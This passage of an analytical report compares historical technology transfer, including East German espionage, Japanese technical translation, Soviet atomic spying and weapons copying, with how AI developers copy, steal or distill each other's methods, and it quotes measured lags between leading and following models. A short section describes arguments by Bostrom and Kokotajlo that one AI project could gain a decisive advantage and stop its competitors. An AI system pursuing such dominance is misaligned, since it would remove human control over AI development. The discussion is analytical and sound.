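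Receiving knowledge can also weaken a recipient's own research. Glitz and Meyersson found that espionage tended to crowd out ordinary research and development in East Germany. The historian Kristie Macrakis, whose work they discuss, considers the espionage programme a failure because the country put more and more into stealing technology and its own innovation suffered. Glitz and Meyersson disagree with her about the overall result, since productivity rose despite this effect. The trained Chinese plants, by contrast, used what they had learned to build up their own research. An AI developer that cuts its research because it can copy a rival may find the next method harder to absorb.

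### Japan's technical library

Japan's experience in the late nineteenth century suggests that good documents can help a great deal, although the steel plants and the managers' answers both suggest that documents are of little use without skilled people. For *Codification, Technology Absorption, and the Globalization of the Industrial Revolution*, Juhász, Sakabe and Weinstein (2025) searched library catalogues for technical books in 33 languages. In 1870, 84% of these books were in English, French, German or Italian. There were 71 in Arabic and not many more in Japanese.

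Even a determined reader could have trouble learning from foreign technical books. The founder of Japan's first mechanised cotton mill learned about the industry from an English book. He could read Dutch but not English, so a translator in Nagasaki spent a year translating it for him. The mill opened in 1867, eleven years after a local lord had hired the founder as a technical adviser.

Translating into Japanese was difficult because the language had no words for inventions such as the telegraph or the steam engine, and translators needed to agree on new ones. The government set up an institute to write English–Japanese dictionaries, which appeared in 1862 and 1871. The government also employed most translators of technical books. Translators produced only eight Japanese versions of Western technical books between 1500 and 1860, but the total reached 608 by 1900. Japanese authors wrote many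 more themselves, and by 1890 only English and French had more technical books than Japanese.

Soon afterwards, Japan's exports shifted towards manufactured goods. Their share was about a quarter until 1883, then rose to around 60% by 1896 and stayed there. No other country in the sample shifted towards manufacturing as strongly.

Many other things were changing in Japan at the time, so Juhász and colleagues tested whether the books mattered by checking whether the industries that could learn the most from Western texts grew fastest. They measured how similar the wording of each industry's English manuals was to that of British patents from 1780 to 1852. Textile manuals share many terms with the patents, while charcoal-making manuals share few, so new British technology was probably more useful to textile makers. An industry one standard deviation higher on this measure had annual export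 growth 12 percentage points higher and annual productivity growth 1.2 points higher.

The pattern appeared in Japan only after the books did. It also appeared, more weakly, in regions where people spoke English, French, German or Italian, but not, on average, in other regions. This makes it hard to argue that textiles were simply easier to modernise than charcoal everywhere.

But the government paid for much more than books. It hired 2,400 foreign instructors and advisers, who worked a total of 9,506 person-years, or about four years each. It sent students abroad and founded an engineering college where Scottish and other foreign staff taught in English. By 1890, 91% of boys and 72% of girls were enrolled in elementary school. Juhász and colleagues therefore describe access to technical texts as necessary but not sufficient for industrialisation.

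They point out that Japan had made most of its reforms and passed its busiest period of hiring foreigners by 1875, but its exports didn't change for almost another decade. This is some evidence that instructors alone were not enough. It is less helpful for separating the effect of books from that of schools, because the number of people who could read a technical manual grew along with the number of manuals. Educated workers may also have been most useful in the industries that used British technology.

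Still, any number of mills could use the same translated book, whereas a Soviet expert in China could train only one plant at a time, on a visit meant to last about three years. Once a recipient has enough people who can understand written knowledge, teaching the staff of each additional factory costs little. Perhaps the best way to reconcile the Japanese and Chinese results is to suppose that teachers are essential for training the first group of competent engineers, who can then learn most of what else they need from texts.

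### How far the comparison with AI holds

The findings on absorptive capacity probably apply to AI. A recipient can follow a leader's design closely and still have trouble when it needs to change something, as the workers at Tangshan did. In the speedrun benchmark, o3-mini had similar trouble once it had to build on its own code. An established AI developer with its own experiments and software should also make better use of a stolen memo than a new company with the same chips.

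Other parts of the comparison are much less convincing. A furnace must be built in a factory and carried by rail, and two furnaces made from the same drawing may work differently. A copy of a program is identical to the original and costs almost nothing to make. The copy also preserves details whose importance nobody has noticed. AI developers should therefore need less teaching than steelworkers to reproduce a rival's existing system, though perhaps not to improve on it.

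AI researchers can also test their understanding faster. A steel plant that adopted a new process in the 1960s had to spend tens of millions of yuan on equipment before it could find out whether it had got everything right. An AI team can try a new training method on a small model overnight. Faster testing lowers the absorption cost and gives a team without a teacher a better chance of finding what the documents left out. The advantage shrinks as models get larger and tests get more expensive.

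Compute takes the place of the factory in AI development, but chips are easier to reuse than the Soviet machines, which were so specialised that nobody could easily move them from one project to another. A developer can use the same chips for almost any design, so a company that already has enough of them can adopt a rival's method without building anything new. The 65% average for imitation is probably too high for such a company, because it includes the cost of new factories. A company without enough chips is like Taiyuan waiting for a furnace. It is worse off in one respect, because it needs the same chips to run the experiments that would help it absorb the knowledge.

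AI technology also goes out of date much sooner. Plants that received Soviet machines but no training had an advantage that peaked after seven years and disappeared about a decade later. At the eight-month halving rate mentioned earlier, a copied model loses most of its advantage within two years, so knowing how to build the next one should matter sooner than it did in steel.

Finally, AI models can now do some of the teaching. Japan had to bring in foreign instructors and pay them for years, which took about 2% of government spending in 1876. A company with a stolen design can ask a capable AI model to explain it, write the missing code and plan the first experiments, although the model will probably help less with methods that only the leading company has used.

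## What did shared and stolen weapons designs save?

Soviet spies in the 1940s concentrated on one project, the American atomic bomb, whereas East Germany's spies gathered improvements for many industries at once. Historians can therefore judge more directly how much time the stolen knowledge saved the Soviet Union. Their estimates range from some months to about three years.

### What Soviet spies learned

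The first important document came from Britain, where a government committee of physicists reported in July 1941 that a bomb was possible. British officials shared the report with American scientists, and in October President Roosevelt approved further work. A Soviet agent's copy reached Moscow that month, but nobody acted on it. David Holloway, a historian at Stanford, gives two reasons in the Nuclear Museum's *David Holloway’s Interview* (2018): the German army was advancing on Moscow, and Lavrentiy Beria, who ran the secret police, suspected a trap. Stalin set up a small research project a year later and made the bomb his top priority only after the United States destroyed Hiroshima in August 1945.

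More detailed information came from Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who joined the British team at Los Alamos, the American weapons laboratory, in 1944. He gave Moscow a description of the plutonium bomb and measurements of plutonium, which Soviet scientists had no samples of. Ted Hall, a 19-year-old physicist at the same laboratory, also supplied the design, and having a second source made disinformation seem less likely. The historians John Earl Haynes, Harvey Klehr and Alexander Vassiliev estimate that Soviet intelligence obtained about 10,000 pages in total from the American project.

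Some of the useful information was public. In August 1945 the American government published a history of its atomic bomb project. The history left out how the plutonium bomb worked but revealed that the Americans had produced two usable bomb materials. The history and Fuchs's documents together gave the Soviet team the confidence to try fewer approaches at once than the Americans had.

Igor Kurchatov, who led the Soviet bomb project, wrote to a senior official that espionage had let his team "bypass many very labor-intensive phases of working out the problem", according to Carnegie Quarterly's *Stalin & the Bomb* (1995), a summary of Holloway's book. But the sociologist MacKenzie, in *Knowing Machines*, quotes Yuli Khariton, the bomb's chief designer, as recalling that Fuchs's information "did not lessen substantially the volume of experimental work", because Soviet scientists had to repeat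 all the calculations and experiments.

Both men had reasons to misrepresent how much the intelligence helped. Kurchatov was writing to one of the few people who knew about it, and presumably wanted more of it. Khariton was speaking decades later, when Soviet physicists had just learned that some of the work they were proud of had come from spies. But the two men may also have been describing different things, since a team that knows the answer can avoid most of the approaches that would fail and may still have to check every step.

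Secrecy made the checking take more work. Kurchatov could not tell his colleagues where his ideas came from, so he suggested promising lines of research in meetings and let them do the work independently. This gained him a reputation for extraordinary scientific intuition. The scientists also believed that they might be shot if the first test failed, so they had a strong reason to check everything.

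### How much sooner the bomb was ready

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, four years after its crash programme began. According to Carnegie Quarterly, the best estimates are that it could have built one by 1951 or 1952 without intelligence about the American bomb. The programme would then have taken about 5.4 to 7.4 years, so espionage shortened it by about 25% to 45%. The Federation of American Scientists repeats estimates that espionage saved about two years, or a third of the time.

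Holloway's reason for not putting the saving higher is that Soviet physicists were already so good. Khariton and a colleague had published papers on nuclear chain reactions in 1939 and 1940, and by 1941 they had worked out that a bomb would need only kilograms of material. The same ability let them use what the spies sent. The Soviet Union tested a bomb of its own design in September 1951, which makes the earlier of the two dates plausible.

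In *Why spy?*, Wellerstein (2015), a historian of nuclear secrecy, doubts that anyone can reliably estimate the saving, since the Soviet team redid all the work. In the late 1940s, he writes, many scientists argued that the only real secret was that a bomb could work, and that Hiroshima had revealed it. General Leslie Groves, who ran the American project, thought that industrial know-how was full of tricks that a rival would find laborious to reinvent, and that written versions of them would speed the rival up. Wellerstein sees some merit in both views. The scientists were asking whether secrecy could preserve the American monopoly for good, while Groves cared about how much time and money a rival would need to end it.

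### Uranium and factories

Kurchatov's first schedule called for the bomb to be ready in 1947. He missed that date by two years even though he had the American design, mainly because the Soviet Union lacked the materials.

In August 1945 the Soviet programme did not know where its uranium would come from. Khariton had found 100 tons of uranium oxide hidden in a small town in Germany that spring. Holloway told the Nuclear Museum that Kurchatov reckoned this saved a year in building the first experimental reactor. If the rest of the programme was waiting for that reactor, one shipment of raw material saved perhaps half as much time as all the spying. Problems with plutonium production later forced the team to close a reactor for a year, and the enrichment plants produced no highly enriched uranium until 1951.

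This last date also limits how much time the stolen design could have saved. Holloway believes the Soviet Union would have started with a simpler uranium bomb if it could have enriched uranium sooner. Without Fuchs's description of the plutonium bomb, it could have waited for the uranium and tested the simpler bomb in 1951 or soon after. So the design probably saved no more than two or three years. Spies also sent some information about enrichment, but Wellerstein thinks Soviet engineers had to work out most of that process themselves.

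The workforce shows how little of the job a bomb design could replace. Official Soviet figures for 1951 count more than 600,000 people:

- about 200,000 mining uranium in Eastern Europe;
- more than 100,000 prospecting and mining in the Soviet Union;
- more than 200,000 in construction;
- about 100,000 in the weapons laboratory, the enrichment plants and plutonium production.

Roughly five-sixths of the Soviet project's workers were digging or building, and the project would have needed them whatever the spies sent. The American project had similar proportions. At the peak, 45,000 people were building the plutonium reactors at Hanford, while Los Alamos had a technical staff of about 3,000.

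A country that received a design for the bomb still had to pay for mines and plants, which made up most of the cost. An AI developer that received a design would still have to pay for its final training runs, but these are only a small part of AI research spending. An equally good stolen design could therefore save an AI developer a much larger share of its costs than it saved the Soviet Union.

### Britain after 1946

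Britain relied mainly on people's memories of the American work, whereas the Soviet Union had documents. More than 20 members of Britain's wartime mission had worked at Los Alamos, but a 1946 law ended American cooperation, and they had to leave their written records behind. Back in Britain they compiled a manual from memory, hoping to copy the American bomb without repeating "all the laborious Los Alamos work". Fuchs was especially helpful because spying had given him an outstanding memory for the details and he had taken some papers with him.

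Britain took five years to build its copy, from 1947 to October 1952, while the original took about three. In 1944 British planners had expected to need fewer than 400 staff for all their atomic research. By early 1952 they had more than 5,000, not counting industrial workers, and over 1,000 of these staff worked on the weapon.

According to MacKenzie, the former Los Alamos scientists could list the bomb's components and explain its principle, but they had worked in different parts of the laboratory, and none of them had seen everything. They knew what the finished parts should look like better than they knew how to make them. For example, nobody in the group could make some of the equipment for handling plutonium. They also had to repeat experiments whose detailed results were still in New Mexico.

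Britain also wanted a slightly different bomb. Its planners thought it unsafe for an aircraft to take off with a fully assembled weapon, so they changed the design twice. By the end, the team was no longer copying a design known to work.

Britain took a year longer with experienced people than the Soviet Union did with documents alone, but this is poor evidence that documents are worth more than experience, because the Soviet project had more support. Stalin told Kurchatov to ask for whatever he liked, while the British project had less to spend on producing materials and had trouble getting other government organisations to release skilled staff. With the same money and priority, Britain might well have been faster.

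### Pakistan, Libya and Iraq

A recipient can get much more than Fuchs supplied and still make slow progress. In 1982, China reportedly gave Pakistan the blueprints of a tested bomb and enough enriched uranium for two bombs. The historian Dennis, in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, thinks this did very little to speed up Pakistan's own bomb. MacKenzie cites American officials who believed Pakistan needed several years to master the design.

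Libya was due to receive even more. Abdul Qadeer Khan, who had worked on Pakistan's enrichment programme and sold nuclear technology abroad, apparently promised it a turnkey system that covered everything up to shaping the finished material. Dennis doubts that anyone in Libya could have used it. Its leader, Muammar Gaddafi, had bought advanced Western weapons that nobody in his armed forces could operate. Libya would have depended on its supplier for every skilled job and had no good way to tell whether the equipment was defective. It gave up the programme in December 2003 without having built a bomb.

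Libya never seems to have received the full package, so its failure doesn't prove that a country with every component would still have failed. Iraq provides better evidence, because international inspectors examined its programme closely after the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had searched the scientific literature thoroughly, had plenty of computing power and had bought much of the specialised equipment it wanted from Western companies. Yet after trying to build a bomb since the mid-1970s, it still had no final design. MacKenzie reports that a lack of skilled staff held back both the uranium work and the design. But Israel had bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, and foreign governments intercepted some of the purchases, so the lack of skill was only one cause.

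### Could a country forget how to build a weapon?

Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi made these histories part of a more general argument in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995). They start from the idea, familiar from Collins's laser builders, that some skills pass only from person to person. If weapons design depends on such skills, it could be partly lost. After perhaps two generations without design or production, even people with all the old drawings would have to reinvent some of the work.

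They offer three kinds of evidence. The first is that the original physicists badly underestimated the job. The initial plan for Los Alamos was for 43 people, including five secretaries, but the technical staff eventually grew to about 70 times that number. Most of the extra work was practical engineering rather than filling gaps in the physics.

The second comes from interviews with nearly 50 current and retired staff of weapons laboratories. The designers insisted that even their best computer models were only approximations, and that they relied on judgement acquired by working alongside experienced colleagues. Dennis adds that an American laboratory needs about ten years to turn an excellent astrophysicist into a good designer. MacKenzie and Spinardi admit that many designers opposed a ban on nuclear tests, and so had an interest in saying that computers could not replace experience,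 but the minority who supported a ban agreed that judgement was important.

Third, the later programmes were slow. The dates below come from MacKenzie.

| Programme | Knowledge received | Start to first atomic test | From there to first hydrogen bomb |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | British research | 3 years (1942–45) | 7 years |
| Soviet Union | American documents | 4 years (1945–49) | 4 years |
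| Britain | Los Alamos veterans and their manual | 5 years (1947–52) | 5 years |
| France | No copied design | 5 years (1955–60) | 8 years |
| China | Soviet training and plant designs, but no detailed bomb design | about 9 years (1955–64) | 3 years |

None of the countries that followed built its first atomic bomb faster than the Americans had, although all of them knew that it could work. But the Soviet Union, France and China had no experienced bomb designers from abroad, and their first tests all worked. This is an objection to the idea that essential skills can pass only from person to person.

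MacKenzie and Spinardi reply that these countries reinvented the skills, with large staffs and much effort. That seems right, but it weakens their claim, because it means that a lack of tacit knowledge raises a recipient's costs without preventing it from finishing a weapon. Dennis similarly concludes that a programme without such knowledge fails more often early on, costs more and takes longer. Recipients can also get part of the skill elsewhere. For instance, foreign cooperation on nuclear power made South Africa's engineers more competent before the country built its own weapons.

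The dates are weaker evidence than they look, because every country in the table also had to produce its own material. MacKenzie and Spinardi concede that nobody knows how long the design work alone would have taken. The dates for hydrogen bombs better show the effect of design knowledge, since each country already had a nuclear industry by then. Three of the four followers were faster than the United States, which MacKenzie and Spinardi take as a sign that tacit knowledge matters less at that stage. Knowing that a hydrogen bomb was possible may also have helped more than knowing that an atomic bomb was, because the Americans had seriously doubted whether their early hydrogen bomb ideas would work.

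Livermore, the second American weapons laboratory, opened in 1952 with full access to the written knowledge of Los Alamos, but its first two tests failed badly. In one, the explosion was too weak to knock down the tower holding the device. Livermore had deliberately tried something new, so these failures are better evidence of how hard it is to go beyond a known design than of how hard it is to copy one.

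The argument still has supporters, including Ritchie (2023), whose *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* lists the erosion of tacit knowledge among the things that would make disarmament harder to reverse.

### Have weapons become harder to copy?

Theories of international relations often assume that a country that is behind can catch up cheaply by using the leader's research, an "advantage of backwardness". In *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (2019), the political scientists Gilli and Gilli argue that this advantage has largely disappeared for advanced weapons, and that "imitation no longer saves time or money". They argue that weapons have become exponentially more complex, and the know-how for making them so specialised that neither general industrial skill nor stolen files can replace it. "What cannot be written down can hardly be stolen", they write on the defence website War on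 the Rocks, quoting the former US defence secretary Ashton Carter and his co-authors.

Complexity could have this effect because each added part is another chance for the copy to fail. Suppose someone copying a machine has a 99% chance of getting each part right. If the machine has 10 parts that all have to work, the copy works 90% of the time. With 100 parts, it works only 37% of the time, and each part would have to be right 99.9% of the time to return to 90%. Those last small improvements in quality are usually the ones an observer can't see in the finished product.

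Gilli and Gilli compare two rivalries. Britain's HMS Dreadnought made earlier battleships obsolete when it entered service in 1906, and Germany had a comparable ship in service by 1909. America's F-22 stealth fighter entered service in 2005, and China's rival fighter, the J-20, in 2017. China's lag was about four times as long as Germany's, even though China could use computers and electronic spying.

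Engines seem to have been a large part of China's difficulty. *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (Gilli and Gilli, The Diplomat, 2019) lists engines, stealth and aerospace software among the technologies in which China was behind, and describes trouble with the engine of an older aircraft, the J-15. China had based the J-15 on a Soviet-designed prototype that it bought from Ukraine in about 2001, and flew its own version in 2009. Its engineers could copy the shape of an aircraft by measuring it, but the strength of a turbine blade depends on how the metal was made, which is much harder to work out from the blade.

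China began developing the WS-10, an engine for such fighters, in the mid-1980s. China had Western and Russian engines to study, but the WS-10 took roughly 25 years to reach regular service, around 2010. The American F100, the F-15's engine, took about six years from contract to service in the 1970s, after earlier research. China had to fit Russian engines to its first J-20 fighters, although by 2021 it was showing the aircraft with Chinese ones.

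This supports the claim that complex machines are slow to copy, but not the stronger claim that copying saves nothing. China started with far less experience than the American manufacturer and might have needed 35 years without any foreign engines to examine. In that case, copying would have saved it ten years, even though its progress still looked poor compared with the American manufacturer's.

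Others give foreign technology more credit. James Lewis, a technology analyst, told a commission that advises the US Congress in 2014 that China's weapons production had improved mainly through better manufacturing and access to foreign components and technology, by both trade and espionage (USCC, *Factors influencing the advancement of China's military technology*). Robert Farley, another political scientist, objects in The Diplomat's *From the Dreadnought to Modern Stealth* (2019) that the Dreadnought mostly combined existing technologies, which would make it an unusually easy ship to match. Farley also thinks that Gilli and Gilli neglect export controls, patents and the arms trade. If laws kept China from buying the tools it needed, some of the delay came from those laws rather than from the complexity of the weapons.

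The Soviet copy of the American B-29 bomber shows how much time imitation could save on a less complex machine. In 1944 several B-29s made emergency landings in the Soviet Far East after attacking Japanese targets. Stalin ordered an exact copy in June 1945, and the result, the Tu-4, first flew 23 months later, in May 1947. The B-29 had taken 32 months from the US Army's request for designs to its first flight, so the copy took a little over a quarter less time. Copying probably saved more than that, since Soviet designers had little experience with such advanced bombers and might have needed longer than the Americans to design their own.

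The Soviet team had whole aircraft to take apart, an enormous aircraft industry and a suitable engine of its own, which it used instead of copying the American one. But the Tu-4 was soon outdated. The B-47, a much faster American jet bomber, first flew seven months after it.

### What the larger savings had in common

Skill in related work seems to have mattered more than how complete the information was. German shipbuilders already made battleships and Soviet engineers already made bombers, so they needed only what was new, while Libya would have needed almost everything else as well.

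The saving also depended on whether the lack of a design was what delayed the recipient. Soviet factories could start on the Tu-4 almost as soon as they had the drawings, but a bomb design was of limited use until plutonium was available.

Recipients saved more when they wanted to copy the leader's design exactly. Stalin insisted that the Tu-4's designers copy the B-29 as it was, and Khariton set aside his own design because using the American one was less risky. Britain's extra safety requirement made its team solve problems that the Americans had never faced. AI developers are usually closer to Britain's position, because they want to fit a borrowed method into a different model.

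These comparisons use a small and unrepresentative set of cases. Every nuclear programme after China's began in secret, and a government that copies a weapon successfully has little reason to admit it. Failed attempts leave even less evidence. Iraq's and Libya's are well known because inspectors gained access, and similar failures elsewhere may remain unknown. We can't easily tell whether the missing cases would raise or lower the average saving.

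A more basic problem is that nobody can rerun the Soviet project without Fuchs for comparison. The nearest thing to an experiment came in 1948, when Fuchs passed on an early American idea for a hydrogen bomb. The Soviet leadership set up two groups to study such weapons and, as Holloway told the Nuclear Museum, showed the stolen information to only one of them. The first Soviet hydrogen bomb, tested in August 1953, used an idea that the physicist Andrei Sakharov came up with in the other group. By then the Americans had moved on from the approach Fuchs described. The two groups had different members, so the comparison is rough, but the stolen idea apparently gave its recipients no head start.

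## How does transferred knowledge change the gap between leading and following developers?

A developer that uses a rival's knowledge to save a year of work doesn't necessarily get a year closer to the rival, because the rival keeps working. People have argued since at least 2008 about whether AI developers will learn from each other fast enough to stay close together.

### Would AI projects share enough to stay level?

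In December 2008, the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of advanced AI, debated online whether one AI project could suddenly pull far ahead of the rest of the world. Yudkowsky thought it could, because one AI system's improvements would be hard to use in another. He argued that nobody could buy part of what one program had learned and add it to a different program. Even two AIs with identical code might store what they learned about apples in incompatible forms, so it would be easier to share the raw data and have each system learn from it.

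He expected the same problem with changes to an AI's code. General algorithms could spread, but only a few had ever come into wide use. AIs clever enough to adapt each other's insights would already be able to do AI research. An AI that improved itself before AIs reached that level would therefore keep most of the benefit.

Hanson replied that new technologies usually start in many incompatible versions, then converge as companies settle on standards and build on each other's improvements. Anyone who insists on an odd design falls behind. He also thought an intelligent system would need a huge amount of content as well as a good design, so a loner starting from scratch would rarely beat groups that pooled their content. Leaks and shared standards would reduce inequality between projects even if nobody meant to cooperate.

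AI development in 2026 resembles Hanson's description because nearly all leading models use some version of the transformer, so a trick that works at one company often works at another. But Yudkowsky was right that developers rarely transplant learned knowledge directly between models of different designs. In distillation, the student model has to relearn a skill from text, which is close to what he described. Hanson and Yudkowsky mainly disagreed about what happens when AI systems do most of the work of improving AI, and this evidence doesn't settle that question.

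In his 2014 book on superintelligence, the philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested that a lead of some months might be enough for the first superintelligent system to stop all its competitors, according to *Superintelligence* (2020), a reader's summary of the book's fifth chapter. The outcome depends largely on the length of the "takeoff", the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Bostrom observed that in past technology races the closest follower was usually a few months to a few years behind. Several projects will therefore probably go through the takeoff together if it lasts decades, but if it lasts a week, the leader will probably finish before anyone else starts. He added that a rival could watch the leader closely and still need many months to switch to a better approach.

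In AI Impacts' *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argued that the leader could lengthen its lead by keeping its own innovations to itself while using whatever others publish or sell. On this view, a lot of sharing could even widen the gap if most of the knowledge flows to the leader. Kokotajlo was disputing the conclusion, which many people had reached, that a slow takeoff would prevent any one project from dominating because projects would trade or steal each other's technology and stay close.

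### From a compute multiplier to months

Suppose AI methods improve steadily, so that the computation needed for a given performance falls by a factor of g every year. After t years, a developer has gained a factor of gᵗ. An insight with a compute multiplier of m provides the same gain immediately, so its value in time is the t for which gᵗ = m:

t = ln m ÷ ln g years

If g is 3 and m is 2, t is 0.693 ÷ 1.099, or 0.63 years, which is about 7.6 months.

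Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite a halving time of eight months, which corresponds to a g of 2.8 a year. Amodei's figure is 4, and the shared progress in the "secret sauce" study comes to about 2.3. All three describe progress up to early 2025, so the current rate could well be higher. The table uses the multiplier sizes that Amodei says companies find often, sometimes and occasionally.

| Compute multiplier (m) | g = 2.3 | g = 3 | g = 4 |
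|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 2.6 months | 2.0 months | 1.6 months |
| 2 | 10 months | 7.6 months | 6 months |
| 10 | 33 months | 25 months | 20 months |

The table assumes that the recipient's supply of chips stays the same, but most leading companies are buying more. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's spending on compute grows about threefold a year and Anthropic's about fourfold. If a company's compute and the efficiency of its methods both triple each year, its effective compute grows ninefold a year. A multiplier of 2 then saves the company only the time it would have needed to double its effective compute anyway, which is ln 2 ÷ ln 9 years, or 3.8 months.

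The advantage also shrinks as the insight spreads. Suppose that a stolen recipe with a multiplier of 2 consists of ten equally useful tricks, and that other companies publish five of them within six months. The remaining five have a combined multiplier of about 1.4, equivalent to 3.8 months at g = 3. Once all ten are public, the thief keeps only the advantage it gained from having better models in the meantime.

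A recipient must train a new model to use most pre-training insights. Epoch AI assumes this takes about three months. A follower that learned everything about a rival's model on the day of its release would still be at least three months behind, even if it had as many chips as the rival and made no mistakes. With a tenth of the chips, the same run would take 30 months, so in practice the follower would have to train a smaller model.

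This delay is shorter for methods that developers can apply to a model they already have, such as reinforcement learning. A follower can also avoid the delay if a spy steals the recipe before the leader starts its final run, because the two companies could then train at the same time.

### Can copying make up for a tenfold compute gap?

Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. In April 2026, Epoch AI considered whether companies with so much less compute could keep up by using it more efficiently. These companies could invent better methods, copy the leaders' methods or train on the outputs of the leaders' models. But each approach narrows the gap only if it helps them more than it helps the leaders, because a tenfold gap stays tenfold if both sides double their efficiency.

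Epoch AI doubts that poorer companies can invent better methods faster than the leaders, who can run more experiments and pay more for staff. Early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for the cost of living. OpenAI and Google also produced the modern language model based on the transformer, the formulas for predicting the benefits of scale, and reasoning models. Scarce compute does give poorer companies a reason to look for savings, and DeepSeek developed well-known ways to compress the memory that attention needs and to simplify reinforcement learning.

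Leading companies benefit from copying as well as followers, because they read followers' papers and examine their open models, and researchers move in both directions. Epoch AI also cites an economic study in which a 10% rise in research spending by companies working on similar technology raised a company's own market value by 2–3%. If that relationship held far beyond the range of the data, a tenfold rise in the other companies' research spending would raise the company's value by a factor of only 1.6 to 2. Epoch AI acknowledges that market value is a poor proxy for AI capability, so this is at most a hint that spillovers are too small to replace ten times as much compute.

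Distillation helps followers more than leaders because it works best with a stronger teacher. Epoch AI thinks distillation probably shrinks the gap several-fold, but not enough to close a tenfold gap in compute. It concludes that companies with a tenth of the compute probably can't fully compete at the frontier, although it doesn't rule out another breakthrough as large as reasoning models.

OpenAI spent only about a tenth of its research compute on final training runs in 2024. A rival with a tenth of OpenAI's research compute could in theory have paid for all of those runs by skipping every experiment, but it would have had nothing left for mistakes. If learning to use others' findings had cost even 10% of what OpenAI spent on experiments, the rival would have needed $0.95 billion, nearly twice its budget. In practice, followers such as MiniMax and Z.ai do run experiments.

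### How far behind are the followers?

The American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) measures the gap with a method from school testing. It gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, then finds the values that best explain which models solved which tasks:

probability of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

A follower's lag is the time since an American model with similar ability came out. CAISI (2026) found that DeepSeek V4 Pro, released in April 2026, was about as capable as GPT-5 and so about eight months behind. GPT-5.5, the best American model in the comparison, had more than ten times DeepSeek V4 Pro's odds of solving a given task.

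On the tests that DeepSeek reported, V4 Pro appeared to be only two months behind. CAISI chose its tests in advance and included some that were not public. On SWE-bench Verified, a well-known public set of programming problems, V4 Pro scored 74% and GPT-5.5 scored 81%. On a private test of translating programs from one language to another, V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. Tests that everyone has had time to prepare for can therefore make followers look much closer to the leaders than they are.

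The gap was somewhat smaller for the next leading Chinese model. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) puts that model, released in June, level with GPT-5.2 from December 2025. In cybersecurity, GLM-5.2 was similar to Claude Opus 4.6, which was only about four months older.

On Epoch AI's index, which combines scores from many tests, Chinese models have been an average of seven months behind American ones since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 months. Open-weight models, many of them Chinese, were three months behind in an analysis from October 2025 and four months in one covering the first part of 2026. The UK's AI Security Institute found a lag of four to seven months in cybersecurity, down from six to ten, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*.

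| Followers | Measured by | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese models since 2023 | Epoch AI | 7 months on average |
| Open-weight models, early 2026 | Epoch AI | 4 months on average |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | CAISI | about 8 months |
| GLM-5.2, June 2026 | CAISI | about 6 months |
| Open-weight models in cybersecurity, August 2026 | UK institute, in The Decoder | 4–7 months |
| Open-weight models in cybersecurity, October 2026 | Epoch AI | 6–7 months |

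The four-month figure understates the gap. Open-weight models were also 8 points behind the best closed models on Epoch AI's index. Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, so an 8-point rise takes about seven months. The four-month and seven-month lags would be the same if the best score rose steadily, but it rises in jumps. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) gives an example from another index, where GLM-5.2 scored 51, matching GPT-5.4, a model 3.4 months older. By then, Claude Fable 5 had already reached 60.

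Percentages can be even more misleading. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the performance gap at around 3%, the lowest on record. A gap of 8 points out of about 158 on Epoch AI's index is only 5%, but closing it takes many months of work.

Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July, was good enough that some people doubted a gap still existed. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that it beat Claude Fable 5, which was about a month old, in tests of building the visible parts of websites. But CAISI and the British institute's *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it significantly below the latest leading models at cyber tasks. Zvi Mowshowitz's *On Kimi K3* estimated that it was at least four months behind overall, and most likely six. He thought its post-training was closer to the frontier than its pre-training. That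 would make sense if methods and examples are easier to copy than compute.

The lag has shortened. SemiAnalysis, a research company, found that open models caught up with GPT-3.5 Turbo in July 2024, about 16 months after its release, and roughly matched GPT-4o in seven months. But Mowshowitz points out that models now improve more each month. At 14 points a year, the frontier advances 4.7 points in four months. At 6 points a year, Epoch AI's rate for models that don't reason, the same advance would take more than nine months.

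These lags offer a rough test of Epoch AI's argument about compute. Suppose a leader's effective compute grows ninefold a year, as in the earlier example. A follower with the same methods and a tenth of the compute would be 12.6 months behind. The measured lags of four to eight months correspond to only about a two- to fourfold gap in effective compute. Followers have therefore narrowed the tenfold gap by a factor of roughly 2 to 5, which fits Epoch AI's guess that they can narrow it severalfold without closing it.

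The calculation can't show how much of that factor comes from transferred knowledge. Followers also have their own ideas and may train their models for popular tests. Some have more compute than MiniMax or Z.ai. All the lags are measured from release dates, so they are too short if leading companies finish their models long before releasing them.

The gap could grow again if the leaders' compute grows faster than everyone else's. If a leader triples its compute in a year and a follower only doubles it, a tenfold gap in compute becomes fifteenfold. Epoch AI quotes Tang Jie of Z.ai, who suspects that the gap between American and Chinese AI is already widening. In November 2026, Ahmed warned in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that chip restrictions and a crackdown on distillation could leave Chinese models as much as nine months behind.

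### Theft, publication and joint projects

A follower closes more of the gap with the leader by stealing knowledge than by exchanging it. Suppose the leader has ten times as much compute as the follower. The leader also has secret methods that multiply its effective compute by 2, while the follower has different methods that multiply its own by 1.3. The table shows each developer's effective compute, assuming the two sets of methods work together.

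| | Leader | Follower | Leader's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both keep their secrets | 20 | 1.3 | 15 times |
| The follower steals the leader's methods | 20 | 2.6 | 7.7 times |
| Both share everything | 26 | 2.6 | 10 times |

After a full exchange, the only remaining gap is in compute. Both companies are better off in absolute terms than before. The follower is as efficient as it would be after the theft, but the leader also gets the follower's methods.

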